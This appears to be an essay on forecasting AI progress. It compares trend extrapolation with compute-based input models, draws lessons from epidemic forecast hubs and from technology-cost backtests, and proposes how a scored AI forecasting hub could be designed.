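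Simple forecasts were hard to beat in both fields. For US deaths the simple forecast was "no change", and for the task time horizon in 2026 it was the line fitted to models released since 2023. The baseline for AI has to be constant growth, because the hubs' "no change" baseline would make every forecaster look good. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the leading task time horizon grows by 3.3 doublings a year, so a forecast of "no change" is 3.3 doublings too low after a year. Against that baseline, a forecaster who missed by a whole doubling would have a relative error of 0.30, far better than the 0.61 of the US hub's ensemble, but could still be less accurate than a constant-growth forecast.

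A forecast of "no change" suits an epidemic because people's caution pushes the reproduction number back towards 1. Nobody has found a force that returns AI's growth rate to a fixed value, although the equations of Whitfill and colleagues have a similar tendency: algorithmic progress settles at a pace proportional to the growth of experimental compute. This gives an exponential baseline some theoretical support, but only while compute grows steadily.

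Restarting from current data also helps outside epidemiology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, backtested two ways of forecasting the costs of 53 technologies. One extends a line fitted to all the past costs, and the other starts from the latest cost and applies the average past rate of change. Starting from the latest cost was more accurate on average, especially at short range.

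METR's estimates for single models are noisy, and a forecast that restarts from an estimate double the true value will be double the true value at every later date. The MechBayes team smoothed out jumps in reported deaths by hand. An AI forecaster can do something similar by measuring how far several recent models lie above or below the trend and restarting from the average.

In both epidemics and AI, feedback matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks, but in AI it can make errors grow instead of correcting them. In the SEIRb model, if the forecast starts with too many infections, the simulated deaths rise, people become more careful, and the forecast moves back towards the truth. In a model where AI speeds up AI research, an overestimate of today's automation leads to an overestimate of next year's research, and so to a larger overestimate of next year's automation. A long-range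 AI forecast should include the feedback, but it should give a much wider range of outcomes than an epidemic forecast.

Averaging forecasts helps only as far as their errors differ, and AI forecasts rest on even less independent evidence than the hub models did. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record up to August 2026 and found that 73% of the quantitative results in his sample came from METR's time-horizon measurements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that forecasters can be more confident when independent trends in compute, benchmark scores and task time horizons point the same way. But compute drives the other two, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. An input model and a trend line make different errors when the growth of an input changes, so they are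 useful to combine.

### Where AI differs from an epidemic

The SIR model's equations follow from how an infection spreads, but no comparable theory explains how compute becomes capability. AI forecasters usually can't observe algorithmic progress, so they estimate it as the growth in performance that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the output growth that labour and capital do not explain.

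Effective compute treats algorithms that are ten times better as equivalent to ten times as much compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until the developer got more chips.

Experiments suggest that the truth lies between these views. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. The paper also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a lenient error target and 29 times as much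 to reach a stricter one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

*GATE* defends compute as the main input because few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. Even if this is true of the past, it doesn't settle how compute and software combine. Epidemic modellers must also infer the transmission rate from past data, which makes the contrast with AI smaller. But they know the size of the population, which limits every forecast.

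Epidemiologists could also test their models many times, because the hubs covered dozens of places and most of these went through several waves. AI has only one history to test against. Its developers do not provide separate trials, because they buy the same chips, hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods. There is also little data on each developer. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR time horizon.

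Hub forecasters learned how they had done within four weeks, whereas a forecast for 2036 gets its only score in 2036. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that forecasters of distant events get few chances to predict, check and improve, and that predicting "no change" can do well for a long time and then fail. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it does not happen in 82% of decades, and in those decades a forecaster who said 0% scores better than one who correctly said 2%. Similarly, until a slowdown in compute comes, a trend line will score better each year than a model that allows for one.

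### Why past data cannot separate the inputs

Compute, research staff and algorithms have all grown together, so several explanations of past progress fit equally well. Economists call this an identification problem. Take a simple model in which the growth of performance is a weighted sum of the growth of compute and the growth of research staff:

$$g_Y = a\,g_C + b\,g_L$$

If performance and compute have both doubled twice a year and staff numbers have doubled once a year, then 2a + b = 2, which many pairs of values for a and b satisfy. The table shows three of these pairs, with growth in doublings a year.

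| Weight on compute (a) | Weight on staff (b) | Growth so far | Growth if compute growth halves | Growth if both halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The three versions disagree only when one input slows and the other does not. Another ten years of steady growth would not help a forecaster choose between them, because each year would give the same equation.

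Whitfill and Wu (2025) faced this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, when they asked whether researchers can replace compute. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if extra research labour can easily make up for a shortage of compute and below 1 if it can't. Using 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

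When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which would allow AI systems to speed up research greatly on a fixed stock of chips. When they allowed for experiments becoming more expensive as the leading models grow, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Both versions fitted the data well, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.98. The data were rough, since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

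Developers' own decisions also bias estimates of algorithmic progress from past models. They try algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use, so the amount they choose depends on how good the algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compares two estimates of the exponent that relates more data to lower error. Controlled experiments that hold algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37, while a study of historical models put it at about 0.04. If the study underestimated the effect of data, it overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, since the two estimates could differ for other reasons.

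The bias can also go the other way. Whitfill simulated a world in which algorithms improved by 45% a year. The usual method gave an estimate of 16.5% when developers with better algorithms tended to use more data, and 93% when they tended to use less. To address the bias, he suggests either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using an outside event that changes how much compute developers have without changing their algorithms.

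### A slowdown in compute, forecast two ways

How much a wrong weight distorts the forecast depends on whether the slowdown happens. Suppose again that performance and compute both double twice a year, and that all the growth in performance actually comes from compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's figures were close to this pattern, because its research compute and the task time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

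Suppose one forecaster extrapolates the trend and expects performance to keep doubling twice a year. Two others model the inputs and expect the growth rate of compute to halve. One of them gives compute the correct weight, 1.0. The other gives it a weight of 0.7, which is 30% too low, and attributes the rest of past performance growth to staff numbers, which keep growing at the old rate.

| Forecast, in doublings a year | Forecast | Error if compute growth halves (actual growth 1) | Error if it does not (actual growth 2) |
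|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 2.0 | 1.0 too high | 0 |
| Input model, correct weight | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 too low |
| Input model, weight 30% too low | 1.3 | 0.3 too high | 0.7 too low |

If the slowdown comes, even the flawed input model has less than a third of the extrapolator's error. The errors accumulate, so after three years the extrapolator is too high by three doublings, or a factor of eight, while the flawed input model is too high by a factor of 1.9.

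If compute keeps growing at the same pace, extrapolation is exactly right, and the input model is too low by one doubling a year even with the correct weight, because its forecast of compute was wrong. With either weight, the input model has the smaller average error only if the slowdown is more likely than not, so its advantage over extrapolation depends on how well its inputs are forecast.

A forecaster who is unsure about the slowdown can run the input model on both compute paths and weight the results by their probabilities, as epidemic modellers do when they turn scenarios into a forecast. Trend extrapolation has no compute path to vary. Averaging the extrapolation with the correctly weighted input model gives 1.5 doublings a year, which is wrong by half a doubling whether or not the slowdown happens.

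### Backtests on other technologies

Researchers have tested the same choice on the cost of manufactured products. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer. They compared six formulas. The two main ones were

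$$\text{Moore's law: } y_t = B e^{-mt}, \qquad \text{Wright's law: } y_t = B x_t^{-w}$$

where y is the cost of one unit, t is time and x is the total number of units produced so far. Moore's law, generalised here from computer chips to any technology, is an extrapolation. Wright's law corresponds to an input model, because cost falls as manufacturers gain experience, and it falls faster if they produce more. The other formulas used annual production, last year's total, or combinations of these variables.

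Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the data before a given date, forecast the later costs and repeated this for every possible date, which gave 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Similarly, individual models in the hub differed far more than classes of model. In the error model that Nagy and colleagues fitted, a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a factor of about 3 after twenty.

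One formula predicted costs from both time and total production, as a forecaster would need to do to separate their effects. It fitted past costs well but made such large and erratic errors on later ones that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They attributed the errors to overfitting and to the difficulty of separating learning from progress that would have happened anyway.

Moore's law and Wright's law performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. If total production x grows as e^{gt} while cost falls as e^{−mt}, cost is also proportional to x^{−m/g}, so the two laws describe the same curve. The solar panel data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) are an example. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year and that of total production rose by 0.318. The ratio, 0.38, is also the exponent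 from fitting Wright's law directly.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the test on 51 technologies. Even when they gave Wright's law the true future production, which no real forecaster would know, it was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. They show that it gains a clear advantage only when the growth of production fluctuates a great deal. Earlier evidence was mixed, with one study finding Wright's law far superior and another finding that costs kept falling exponentially even where experience did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a time trend forecasts just as well under business as usual, but that a government deciding whether to subsidise production needs Wright's law, provided that experience does cause costs to fall.

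The Second World War was the kind of outside event that Whitfill recommends. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production, which depended more on battlefield needs than on prices. Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience no longer rose in step with time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling. Across more than 500 products, experience and a general time trend each explained roughly half of the fall in costs, although these shares varied widely between products.

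If compute and everything else contributed equally to AI progress, halving compute growth would cut performance growth from 2 doublings a year to 1.5. Pure extrapolation would still predict 2, and an input model that credits only compute would predict 1. Weapons factories are weak evidence about AI research, but no similar event in AI has yet let researchers separate the effects of its inputs.

Farmer and Lafond also derived how quickly the error of a trend forecast should grow. If K is the typical size of a year's random deviation from the trend, m the number of past yearly changes and τ the forecast horizon in years, the expected squared error is

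$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from errors in estimating the slope. They are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. METR's series covers about seven years, so half of the expected squared error in a forecast for 2033 would come from uncertainty about the slope, even if the true growth rate never changed. The rate has changed, so the real uncertainty is larger.

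### What a scored comparison for AI would need

A forecast hub for AI could begin with targets that resolve within a year, such as the longest task time horizon on a named version of METR's suite, scores on several benchmarks, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Teams would forecast each target's value on a fixed date (say, 31 December 2027) instead of the date when AI will pass a milestone, so that underestimates and overestimates could be identified on the same day.

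Every forecasting target needs an exact definition. According to Sempere, a fellow forecaster could name at least five definitions of human-level artificial general intelligence. His group defines a "leading lab" as one that, in the past two years, did a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time.

The hub must also plan for changes to the tests. METR measured seven of the systems in Costa's audit on both the old and the January 2026 versions of its suite. A gap of one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A correct forecast of growth on the old suite would therefore look about a sixth too low on the new one. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of this kind would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

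Teams would submit quantiles, as in the epidemic hubs, and the organisers would archive each forecast with its data and code so that nobody could revise it later. They would score the logarithms of time horizons with the WIS, which would express errors in doublings. They would also have to publish the baselines in advance. One could predict no change, and another could start from the latest measurement and apply the average growth of a fixed number of past years, much as Farmer and Lafond do. Fixing that number would stop anyone from choosing the most flattering trend afterwards.

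Each team should declare its model type when it submits. When Rahmandad and colleagues sorted the US hub's models, the documentation ranged from full descriptions with public code to a few lines. An AI hub could ask which inputs a team projects, how it converts them into performance, whether AI speeds up research in its model, and how much its staff adjust the result by judgment. It could also invite teams to submit two versions of a model that differ in one feature, such as the feedback from automation. Comparing versions from the same team would hold the team's skill constant.

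The hub could separate errors in the inputs from errors in the conversion by asking every team to forecast compute, and also to forecast performance under several stated compute paths. Once the actual compute was known, the organisers could score the performance forecasts for the path closest to it, as the scenario hub did for COVID-19. In the example above, this would distinguish the input modeller whose weight was wrong from the one whose compute forecast was wrong. Companies rarely publish the figures this would require, so the hub would need either more disclosure or confidential access like METR's at Anthropic.

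Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that hubs publish each model's score, how much it improves the ensemble, and how its errors correlate with those of other models. This would be especially useful in AI forecasting, where several models share equations and nearly all use METR's data.

A monthly hub with 20 targets and four forecast horizons would collect 960 forecasts a year from each team. But they would all cover the same history, so a single surprise, such as the acceleration of 2026, could decide the teams' ranking. The most informative results would come when compute growth changed, because only then do the two methods make clearly different forecasts. Under OpenAI's projection, that would be around 2028, so the hub would have to start collecting forecasts before then.
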